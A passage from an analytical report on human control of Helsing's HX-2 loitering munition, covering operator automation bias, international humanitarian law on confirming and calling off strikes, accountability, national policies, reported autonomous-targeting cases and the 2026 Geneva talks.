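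Professionals also appear harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. A drone operator has good reason to take the work seriously, so the figures from the general public probably overstate automation bias in a rested operator with one drone.

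None of these experiments tested an operator of a real loitering munition. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied the weapons themselves in their 2023 report *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, which examined 24 models using public information. They concluded that it was becoming less certain how operators control individual targeting decisions. Their evidence covers design and use but does not include an error rate for operators.

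### What Helsing says about its own operators

The experiments support Helsing's warning that a heavy workload makes operators scrutinize AI less. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers.

They also support Helsing's point about the AI's perceived reliability, which is awkward for the company. People followed advice more readily when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If re-identification really were 99.9% accurate, an operator might approve hundreds of correct matches before seeing a wrong one, and would have little reason to expect it.

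The survey barely tests fatigue, which Helsing also mentions. The cadets finished it in a median of 12 minutes, while a single HX-2 flight to a distant target can take an hour.

### One operator and many drones

If ten drones request confirmation within a minute, the operator has six seconds for each. In the shortest rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people had seven seconds and only had to compare one aircraft with three known features. An HX-2 operator would have to turn to a new video, compare the truck with the target report and look for civilians around it.

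The operator could take longer over each check and let the other drones wait. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the tenth drone waits three minutes. It flies about 4 km in that time, a small part of its 100 km range. The delay matters more because it gives the enemy longer to shoot at the drone or jam it, and because the truck may drive away. Launching the drones 30 seconds apart would avoid most of the queue but lose some of the surprise of a simultaneous attack.

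Handling more than one drone also weakens the operator's supervision of each attack, even if every link works. After approving the first truck, the operator turns to the second video while the first drone dives. If a family walked up to the first truck, the video would reach the ground station, but nobody would be watching it. The operator would be able to stop the attack but wouldn't know to, so the link would make little difference once the attack was confirmed.

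A button that approved all ten targets together would turn ten judgements into one, and the operator might approve a farmer's truck along with nine military ones. If the drones also divided the targets among themselves, the operator would no longer know which drone was going where. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody can predict with certainty. This unpredictability matters less if each drone may attack only targets that the operator has approved individually.

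### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a misleading indicator light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

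An HX-2 operator could end up in the same position. Suppose the software marks a farmer's truck as a target, the operator has six seconds to decide and approves it, and the drone kills the farmer. The record would show that a human made the decision. Scherf claims that no machine in Helsing's system makes any decision, which would make every mistake a person's. Helsing's Clarity software logs the name of whoever approves a target. This helps accountability, but a name alone does not show how long that person had to decide or how clear the picture was.

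An online participant in the Strasbourg session asked Tallis whether states or companies should answer for illegal harm to civilians when AI selects the targets. He compared the company with a supplier of weapons or bullets, and said that how a system is used is ultimately up to the armed forces and elected governments. He spoke of political and command responsibility as well as responsibility at the front. But unlike a supplier of bullets, a company whose software suggests targets shapes the operator's choice. Article 36 therefore has the better argument in wanting accountability to include the makers, though legal liability is a separate matter.

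### Training and interface limits

Training could make the operator's check more than a formality. The simulator Helsing showed in Nuremberg would help if it regularly presented wrong marks, so that trainees learned to reject them. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. Helsing could also publish how many wrong marks its trainees catch, which would be better evidence of control than a promise to keep a human in the loop.

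The software could require operators to describe what they see before it shows them its label. It could also set a minimum viewing time, prevent operators from approving several targets at once, and limit how many drones one person handles. To protect operators from unfair blame, the system could store the video they saw and the number of other requests waiting at the time.

Explanations from the AI, which Tallis considers a strength, may be less useful. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems, cites research showing that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Measures that make users verify the result work better. The paper also recommends changes to an organisation's procedures. For the HX-2, a commander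 could forbid approvals from a distance at which the operator cannot tell an army truck from a farmer's.

These measures improve the check before confirmation. After the link fails, only limits already stored in the drone can help, such as an expiry time for the approval or a boundary around the target. All of these measures and limits also prevent some attacks. With a minimum of 20 seconds per target, one operator could approve at most three targets a minute, and a customer who bought swarms to have fewer operators and more drones would have a reason to lower the minimum.

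## What does international humanitarian law require before and after confirmation?

The people responsible for an HX-2 attack must meet most of the requirements of international humanitarian law before the drone dives. They must check the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and take all feasible precautions. After confirmation, they must still call off the attack if they learn it would be unlawful. No rule requires the control link to last until impact, but jamming is common near the front, so an operator must allow for losing the link when deciding whether to confirm.

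### The rules and the states they bind

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The table summarises the articles that matter most for a strike drone, based on the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

| Article | Rule | An attack on a truck |
|---|---|---|
| 48 and 52, distinction | Attack only military objectives: objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time | An army truck full of ammunition qualifies, but a farmer's truck full of hay does not |
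| 51, proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | The attacker weighs the loss of the truck to the enemy against the likely harm to people nearby |
| 57, precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | The operator looks for civilians, picks the moment and stays ready to call off the attack |
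| 41, surrender and wounds | Do not attack people who clearly surrender or whom wounds have left defenceless | The crew may not be the target once they raise their hands, unless they fight on or try to escape |
| 36, new weapons | Determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Each state that adopts the HX-2 has to review it |

Ukraine, Russia, Germany and Britain are all parties to the Protocol. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025 and says the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The US Army, which has tried out the HX-2 in Lithuania, must still follow customary law, which according to the ICRC contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities.

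These articles place duties on people and states, whatever the weapon, and none of them mentions a human in the loop. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari cites the British military manual, which applies this to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers, as long as they have some discretion in how to carry out the attack. An HX-2 operator who can refuse a target has that discretion, so the duties apply to both the operator and their commander.

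### Checking the target

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses how reliable it is, judges whether the object is a military objective, and makes sure that the object about to be hit is the one they judged. In an HX-2 attack, the reconnaissance crew does much of the first step, and the operator does the second and third. The software does part of the fourth by tracking the truck that the operator approved.

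The duty applies to the particular truck, so knowing that trucks on a certain road usually carry ammunition is not enough. When a UN tribunal tried the Yugoslav general Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not rely on the mere possibility that enemy forces were inside the walls. Sari recounts that the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

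States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway's manual allows an attack if this is more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". An operator who was 60% sure that a truck belonged to the army could attack under the Norwegian standard, but probably not under the French one. Sari thinks the certainty needed should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do, rather than on a fixed threshold. On that view, an operator should be surer about a truck outside a school than about one in an empty field.

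The check also has to be recent. The ICRC writes that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, during it, so instructions given in advance are not enough on their own. An approval given in Helsing's Clarity software while the truck is still 80 km from the drone would therefore not usually be enough.

Under Norway's manual, an attacker who loses sight of a person they are targeting has to identify that person again. The same requirement would be reasonable for a truck that disappears among trees. But if the link has failed, only the drone's software can re-identify the truck, and lawyers disagree about whether that is good enough.

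The ICRC says that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Sari replies that Article 57 puts the duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack, but does not prescribe which tools they use to fulfil it. He also doubts that technical and legal tasks can be neatly separated, since matching a sensor reading to a stored profile is already part of verification. Sari's argument is fairly strong when a human has approved a truck as the target, because the operator has already made the legal judgement and the software only has to find the same truck. The argument still depends on the software being reliable enough, which the 99.9% figure from Helsing's press day does not establish.

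### A bus beside the truck

Suppose an operator sees an army truck loaded with ammunition driving along a supply road at 40 km/h. They confirm the truck as the target, and the link to the drone fails immediately afterwards. Just before the drone hits, a civilian bus with 40 passengers, travelling the same way at 60 km/h, draws alongside the truck.

Whether the operator broke the law depends on what they knew, or could have found out, when they confirmed the target. The test in Article 51 is the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, so a court would not judge the operator by the outcome alone. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared, according to Sari, that commanders decide based on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

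The bus gains about 5.6 m on the truck every second. If the link failed three seconds before impact, the bus was only 17 m behind, and an operator with a clear picture should have seen it. If the link failed thirty seconds before impact, the bus was about 170 m behind. It might still have been in view, but at 1.8 km the camera assumed earlier would show a 12 m bus as only about 11 pixels long.

The operator also has to consider how long the drone might fly out of contact. The crew can calculate part of this time before launch from the distance, the terrain and the angle of the dive. Jamming adds an unknown amount, but if the drone flies straight to the truck, the total cannot exceed the time from confirmation to impact. A careful operator would therefore assume they may not see the truck again after confirming it, and consider what could reach it before the drone does.

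In its paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC writes that attackers must count all the civilian harm they can reasonably foresee, including harm to people who may be near the target at the time of the strike. Article 51 applies the same test to every weapon. The operator did not have to predict this particular bus, but had to allow for other vehicles on a road that civilians use.

How much traffic matters can be estimated. If the warhead endangers people within 25 m, each overtaking bus spends about nine seconds in the danger zone. If a bus overtakes such a truck every ten minutes on average, an attack at a random moment has about a 1.5% chance of catching one:

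9 seconds ÷ 600 seconds = 0.015

The Protocol has no formula for weighing a small chance of killing 40 people against the likely destruction of one truck, and commanders could reasonably disagree. But the operator can make the chance much smaller by looking at the road. To rule out a bus at this speed getting within 25 m of the truck in thirty seconds, the operator would need to check about 190 m of road behind the truck and 860 m ahead. The distance ahead is longer because an oncoming bus approaches the truck much faster. For a three-second gap, checking about 40 m behind and 110 m ahead would be enough.

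If the operator checked the road and the bus then came out of a side street, the attack was probably lawful, even though it killed civilians. If the bus was already in the picture, or the truck was approaching a crowded bus stop, the operator should have waited. Article 57 also covers the method of attack. The crew might use a relay to keep the link longer, choose a steeper dive, or let the truck leave the village first. If another truck of similar military value is on an emptier road, paragraph 3 requires them to choose that one.

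Article 58 requires each side, including the one under attack, to keep its military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. For example, an army should avoid parking ammunition trucks at a bus station. But under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

### The duty to call off an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This rule could apply to an attack on a truck that has unloaded its ammunition and is now taking wounded soldiers to hospital, since Article 21 protects medical vehicles.

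If the link fails in both directions, the operator never sees the bus, so nothing becomes apparent to them. The law's requirements are less clear when the operator knows about the bus but cannot stop the drone. This could happen if a jammer blocks the commands but not the video, or if a second drone is filming the road.

On one view, the duty to cancel an attack applies only when cancelling is feasible. The ICRC describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, although Article 57(2)(b) does not contain the word "feasible". Germany, Britain and other states understand feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. On this view, an operator who sends an abort command that never arrives has done what they could. A gunner who notices a bus after firing a shell cannot stop the attack either,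 and armies do not treat artillery as unlawful for that reason.

On the other view, the attacker cannot use this excuse so easily, because they chose a weapon they might not be able to recall. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) covers the choice of means and methods. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify leaving out precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If another weapon would have let a human intervene before the strike, the law may require the attacker to use that one.

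The ICRC's paper does not apply directly to a confirmed HX-2 attack, but the article it relies on applies to all weapons, and the same reasoning applies here. An operator who knows that a jammer is beside the road also knows they may become unable to call off the attack. The second view is therefore more convincing, provided there was a real alternative. If the only other weapon in range was a rocket with a larger warhead, which nobody could recall either, the HX-2 was probably the more careful choice.

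Unlike a shell, the HX-2 has a camera and software that recognises objects, so Helsing might be able to make it turn away if a bus appeared next to the truck. Sari discusses a similar option, programming autonomous weapons to break off as soon as they detect a risk to civilians, but points out that this would severely limit their military usefulness. It would also give the enemy a reason to drive ammunition alongside buses, although the Protocol forbids using civilians as shields.

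### Three seconds, thirty seconds and no confirmation

With a three-second gap, both views lead to nearly the same result, because the operator could hardly have stopped the drone in time even with a working link. Losing the link therefore adds little to the risk. Few other weapons could be stopped that late either. The operator's duty was to look at the road before the dive.

With a thirty-second gap, the two views can lead to different results. Under the first, the duty to cancel no longer requires anything once the link has failed, and a court would examine only whether the confirmation was sound. Under the second, the court would also ask whether the crew could have kept control for longer. If the crew had a relay drone ready but left it on the ground to save time, they may have failed to take a feasible precaution, even if the road stayed empty and nobody was hurt. Sari explains that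 the duty to verify targets is one of conduct, so whether attackers have broken it does not depend on whether they caused harm.

The gap also affects a crew that wants to surrender. Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering. An operator without video cannot recognise a surrender, and Helsing has not described software that could. There is also no agreed signal for even a good detector to look for. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The truck remains a military objective after its crew has given up, and the proportionality rule in Article 51 covers only harm to civilians, so it is less clear how an attacker must weigh the lives of surrendered soldiers still standing beside it.

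In an unconfirmed attack, nobody has verified the particular truck. Suppose a commander sends an HX-2 to search the same road for 28 minutes and attack any army truck it finds. If 200 civilian vehicles use the road in that time and the software misidentifies 1% of them as army trucks, it will mark two civilian vehicles as targets. The drone can hit only one vehicle, but it could be one of those two.

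The ICRC would require the commander to assess every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and period. It says that sending an autonomous weapon after a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. This would usually rule out a mission on a busy road, though the commander might be able to make the assessment for a closed military road in open country.

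Sari thinks nobody can finish verifying the target before the search begins, because there is no particular truck to verify yet. The duty to verify continues during the flight, and the drone may carry out part of it. But someone also has to weigh the harm to civilians near whatever truck the drone finds, and Sari reports near universal agreement that AI cannot yet make this judgement well. The commander could have a human make it, which would amount to restoring the confirmation, or have the drone break off the attack whenever it detects civilians.

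Neither Sari nor the ICRC regards every attack of this kind as unlawful under existing law. But the commander could not defend such an attack by declaring the road a combat zone. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo, the judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the zone they took place in, and examined the status of the people targeted in each incident. The commander would also have to explain why a human could not have confirmed the target. If the link was working, confirmation was feasible, and skipping it would be hard to justify.

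### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 requires a state to review the legality of a weapon when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. This review is separate from testing whether the weapon works. A drone that always hits the vehicle it has locked onto could pass every firing trial and still fail the legal review if its software often locked onto the wrong vehicle.

According to the ICRC, reviewers have to understand and predict how an autonomous weapon will behave in its normal or expected use. For the HX-2, a useful review would need separate error rates for target recognition, re-identification and the final dive. It should count missed army trucks separately from civilian trucks marked as targets, and show how the error rates change with smoke, darkness, decoys and civilian traffic. Reviewers would also need to know how long an approval lasts, how far the drone may search after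 losing its target, and whether an abort command still works during the dive.

A review should cover more than the drone. Sari's survey of military doctrine and national guidance shows that a weapon system generally includes the equipment it directly needs to work, such as sensors, control computers and communication links. If Altra selects the targets that the operator sees, the review should also cover Altra's errors.

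Software updates make this work much harder. The ICRC argues that a state must review an autonomous weapon again when a change affects how it selects or engages targets. If Helsing changed the recognition software every two weeks, about as often as Brünjes said battlefield conditions change, it would produce 26 new versions a year. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, so testing every version from scratch would take about 78,000 trials a year. Most of these could be run on recorded video or in simulation, but not in flight.

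Reviewers could reduce the burden by sorting updates by their effects. A change to the radio's frequencies would need little legal attention, whereas a lower threshold for marking trucks would need new tests. Allowing the HX-2 to attack without confirmation would require a full new review, even if Helsing changed only one setting, because earlier conclusions that relied on the operator's check would no longer hold.

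The German government has published its procedure for reviewing weapons, a 2016 defence ministry regulation that Sari cites and that the government annexed to a parliamentary paper. Neither the regulation nor the live-warhead trials in Meppen show what Germany concluded about the HX-2. Britain's tests and the Ukrainian approval that Helsing reported do not show what a legal review examined, since an army can approve a weapon based on its performance. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so a lack of published results would not prove that a state had skipped one.

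### Who answers for a wrongful strike

If the drone kills the passengers on the bus, the operator, their commander, the state and possibly Helsing could have to answer for it, but under different rules.

The operator could face prosecution for a war crime if they saw the bus, knew that the deaths would be excessive and confirmed the truck anyway. Article 85 of the Protocol requires intent and knowledge for this crime. An operator who overlooked the bus because they had six seconds to decide would probably not meet that standard, although their army might discipline them.

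**The commander** has their own duties under Article 57 when planning the attack, such as when deciding how many drones one operator handles. Under Article 86, they can be responsible for a subordinate's violation if they knew of it, or had information that should have warned them, and did not take feasible steps to prevent it. A commander who had read reports of operators approving targets without looking, and changed nothing, would have a weak defence.

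**The state** is responsible under Article 91 for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations even if nobody proves that a particular soldier committed a crime. But there has to be a violation, so the passengers' families might have no claim under this article if the crew had taken every feasible precaution.

**The manufacturer** has no direct duties under the Protocol. Victims' families might sue Helsing under national law, for example over a defective product, and a manager who knowingly helped with a war crime could face prosecution. The information Helsing provides also affects the responsibility of others. If it had given the army an error rate it knew was too low, the reviewers and the operator would have relied on a false figure.

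### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, a problem known as the responsibility gap. The programmers could not foresee what a learning machine would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

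Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, objects that the argument excuses the people who deploy the weapon too easily. They may not know what it will do at a given moment, but they know it may do something unforeseen and choose to expose others to that risk. He adds that states can compensate victims of wrongs that no commander ordered. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage.

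Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, similarly concludes that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm it does. In his view, designers, manufacturers and operators who had this information share the responsibility. He accepts that there may still be a gap in legal responsibility.

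Sparrow's argument has little force when an HX-2 hits the truck that the operator confirmed, because a person chose the target and others can examine whether the choice was reasonable. The argument has more force if the link fails and the software picks the wrong truck after a search, because the operator did not choose that truck and no engineer foresaw that particular mistake.

Leveringhaus and Miller would then assign responsibility to the people who allowed the drone to search without a link. This is convincing if those people knew and accepted the error rate, or sent the drone out without asking what it was. But accepting a known risk is not the same as intending to kill civilians, so a criminal court might acquit everyone involved. The state could still owe compensation if it broke the law, for example by allowing such searches without an adequate review.

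## Who could allow attacks without confirmation?

For an HX-2 to attack without confirmation, Helsing would have to supply the function, the government that bought the drone would have to permit it, and a commander would have to order its use. It is unclear whether a customer could switch the function on without Helsing's help. Neither Helsing nor the governments of Germany, Britain and Ukraine have permanently ruled out such attacks.

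### The condition on Helsing's restraint

At the press day in July 2025, Brünjes qualified Helsing's moral refusal to take the human out of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. A full-scale war with Russia or China "would be a different question", Resilience Media reported, because a side that held back could lose to an enemy without such scruples. In Brünjes's view, people should be aware of the ethical questions but cannot lose a war over them.

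Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale war with Russia since 2022, so Brünjes presumably meant a war that NATO countries fight themselves. In a war in Lithuania or Poland, targets would also be close to kindergartens and civilian traffic. The danger to civilians would be much the same as in Ukraine, but Helsing's customers would lose more by holding back. Brünjes did not say who would decide that these losses had become too high.

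Helsing's managers had heard in briefings that the German army alone might use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a war with Russia. If each needed one confirmation of 20 seconds, the checks would take about 11 hours of work a day:

2,000 × 20 seconds = 40,000 seconds ≈ 11 hours

A dozen operators could check all 2,000 drones even if every drone reached its target within the same hour, so a shortage of people would be a poor reason to drop the check. Jamming would be a better reason, because if it turned back 30% of the drones before confirmation, 600 a day would fail to attack. Commanders would then have a strong motive to ask for a drone that could attack without approval.

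### Who controls the software

According to Brünjes's account to Ukrinform, Helsing withheld from Ukraine the ability to attack without confirmation. If so, the company could decide differently for another customer or at another time. But he also called the limit on automatic target recognition Ukraine's own choice. If he meant the same restriction both times, it is unclear whether Helsing or Ukraine made the decision.

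Helsing writes the drones' software, so it could leave out the function that allows attacks without confirmation. Adding the function later would be hard if the drones accept only software with Helsing's digital signature, a code that proves who issued a program and that nobody has altered it since. Helsing has not said whether it leaves the function out or only disables it. Armies dislike depending on a supplier's permission in wartime, so a large customer would probably want to be able to switch the function on without Helsing.

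A buying government can forbid unconfirmed attacks in its orders to the troops, even if the drone is capable of them. It can also require in the contract that the drone be able to attack without confirmation. Germany has further control because Helsing is a German company. The German constitution allows companies to make and trade in weapons of war only with the federal government's permission, and export controls also cover military software. If Helsing wanted to send Ukraine an update that removed the confirmation step, Germany could probably stop it.

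Less is known about what a commander can change in the field. Janes reports that crews can use Helsing's ground stations to upload a mission, take control of a drone and designate a target, and that Helsing worked closely with Ukrainian users to develop these functions. None of the three lets crews turn off the confirmation step, but the list is not complete.

A commander could also get round the confirmation rule without changing the software, by ordering operators to approve every vehicle it marks on a certain road. The HX-2 would still wait for an operator's click before each attack, and Helsing could still say that a human had decided.

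### Germany

Germany pays for Helsing drones for Ukraine and is buying the HX-2 for its own army, so its view of human control matters more to Helsing than most other governments' views. In 2020, the German government told Left Party members of parliament that a human must decide on, control and be responsible for the use of a weapon "as such", including the limits and conditions of that use. In particular, it said the decision to use lethal force must stay with humans.

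Eckert, who writes for the investigative outlet CORRECTIV, compared that answer with the Bundeswehr's new AI concept and with a reply he received from the defence ministry in September 2026. The ministry still says that humans decide on the use of military force, but that how far a weapon's partly autonomous functions may go in an armed conflict depends on the individual case.

The ministry gave two examples. In one, a human releases a warship's defence system, which then fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. In the other, without further human interaction, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers.

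Navies have used automatic defences of the first kind for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and aircraft. Suppressive fire is more contentious because its targets are people. It is meant to keep enemy soldiers under cover so they cannot shoot, and it often kills them. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Germany's example conflicts with this if the weapon selects where to aim, but is closer to artillery if it fires only at positions an officer has marked.

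In the new concept, the Bundeswehr says Germany is committed to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, and that human control is not the same as human interaction. A weapon could therefore count as controlled while nobody is operating it, as long as people are involved somewhere in the kill chain. The ministry did not tell Eckert which steps a human must carry out, and said it could not define human control in general terms.

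The government's position may have changed less since 2020 than it seems. The use of a weapon "as such" could already have meant the operation as a whole, with its limits, rather than every single shot. But the government did not say so then, and the ministry now openly accepts that some strikes need no further human action.

A confirmed attack without a link fits both the old position and the new one, because a human has decided to use force against that particular truck. An unconfirmed attack would have been hard to justify in 2020. Under the new wording, an officer might declare an enemy-held wood open to attack for an hour, let ten HX-2s strike any military vehicle they found there, and argue that human judgement went into choosing the place, the time and the type of target. What the ministry told Eckert neither clearly forbids this nor approves it.

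According to Eckert, Germany also argued at the UN talks in Geneva that a human does not need permanent direct control of a weapon. A rule requiring such control would also ban most homing missiles, so the demand is modest if it only protects weapons like the HX-2 during their final dive. It is much larger if Germany will not name any step that must remain with a human.

### Britain and Ukraine

Germany's new wording resembles Britain's 2022 standard of "context-appropriate human involvement". The British government said at the time that this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Setting limits beforehand requires neither a link nor a confirmation. British policy could therefore permit an HX-2 to attack without confirmation if the limits suited the surroundings, for example on an evacuated stretch of the front.

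Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, according to former Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. By late August 2026, nobody had reported deaths from these attacks. Crimea is Ukrainian territory under international law, and civilians live there, so Ukraine evidently does not consider Brünjes's argument about flying over Ukrainian territory decisive everywhere.

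President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Dozens of Ukrainian units already use an AI drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. NPR calls the drone autonomous, but people often use that word for drones that steer themselves only after a pilot has picked the target.

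A government can warn about a technology and still test it against an enemy that is also testing it. If the tests in Crimea succeed, Ukraine may well ask Helsing for the function that Brünjes said it was not getting.

### A Swedish test and a Russian strike

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Two cases that made news in August and September 2026 are relevant to this concern, one from a test range and one from the war.

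The Swedish company Scaleout Systems tested its targeting software in Karlskoga in January 2026, at a demonstration run by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that the drone detected several objects in the snow, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and attacked it with explosives. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button. A pilot with a working link stood by throughout but did not intervene. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

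*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the developer Scaleout, confirms that no operator was in the loop while the drone pursued its target. However, Scaleout calls the aircraft an Airolit S1, whereas InternetUA calls it BAE's ALMA. Scaleout's list of target types includes missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles but no engineering vehicle, and its account does not describe a human-drawn map. The strike is less well documented than the autonomous pursuit. Scaleout calls the event a strike demonstration but does not describe an explosion, and InternetUA notes that BAE's press release did not mention a hit.

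The pilot in Karlskoga was on the loop because he or she could have stopped the attack. But Scaleout designed the software to work without a connection, and writes that the drone can react without an operator if a more valuable target comes into view. An HX-2 that attacked only the target its operator had confirmed could not switch from the truck to a passing radar vehicle. Scaleout also writes that users can run the system at different levels of autonomy, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement, which leaves the armed forces to decide whether to allow attacks without confirmation.

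The label "NATO-backed" is accurate because NATO supported the developer, Scaleout, but this does not mean that NATO commissioned a drone that picks its own targets. According to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), NATO's innovation accelerator selected Scaleout in February 2025 for a project on aerial reconnaissance. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) mentions BAE's cheap attack drone as another project Scaleout has joined.

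The Russian case is harder to check. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported on 24 August that, according to Ukrainian officials and experts, AI had chosen the drone's final target.

According to Meduza's summary of their evidence, the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, and the one from the Zaporizhzhia strike was not encrypted. It held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts, showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software looks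 for something like a propane tank.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody confirmed the target during the flight. They do not show that the software selected the target, because a drone without an antenna could also fly to stored coordinates. The claim that it did depends on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules from two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three.

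Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that this drone crashed into a wall and its debris killed the victims, so they may not have died where the software was aiming. September articles such as Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) repeat the newspaper's report without adding independent evidence.

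If the Ukrainian account is right, people still chose to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. A confirmation step would have done little to protect people there if the operator was willing to blow up the propane tanks.

Both drones used versions of the same Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin. The versions in the Russian drones cost only a few hundred dollars. The Orin is not on sale in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that buyers can get it through resale markets, so hardware is not a major obstacle to building such a weapon. Meduza reports that until now, armies had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target, as is the case with the HX-2. If Russia abandoned that practice, Helsing would face the kind of enemy that Brünjes had in mind.

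### The talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law already applies to all these weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous ones. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Under the compromise, the rules could become binding or remain optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

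Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The ICRC and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for binding rules.

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

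The table shows what each approach would probably mean for the HX-2, assuming that any new text would keep the UN experts' exclusion for targets that people have determined themselves.

| Approach | Confirmed attack without link | Unconfirmed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for autonomous weapons, as the seven states and the ICRC want | Still allowed | Prohibited or tightly limited |
| A nonbinding agreement, as the United States proposed, or no new rules | Still allowed | Each state decides, within existing law |
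| Control that depends on context, as in German and British policy | Allowed | Allowed in some circumstances |
| A binding limit on how long an approval lasts | Allowed in a short dive, doubtful after a long search | Prohibited or tightly limited |

Most of the dispute therefore concerns attacks that Helsing says it does not permit. New rules would prohibit an attack that a human confirmed before the drone lost its link only if they required human supervision until impact or made approvals expire. Brazil's earlier suggestion that the text should refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack points towards an expiry rule. Such a rule could let a drone complete the last three seconds of an attack without a link, but stop it from spending half an hour searching for a truck it had lost track of.

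Any treaty would come late for the HX-2, which the Bundeswehr plans to supply to its brigade in Lithuania from 2027, a year before governments are due to finish negotiating. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The most recent one, on explosive remnants of war, was agreed in 2003 and took effect in 2006. A new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and would apply to Helsing through their national laws and export licences.

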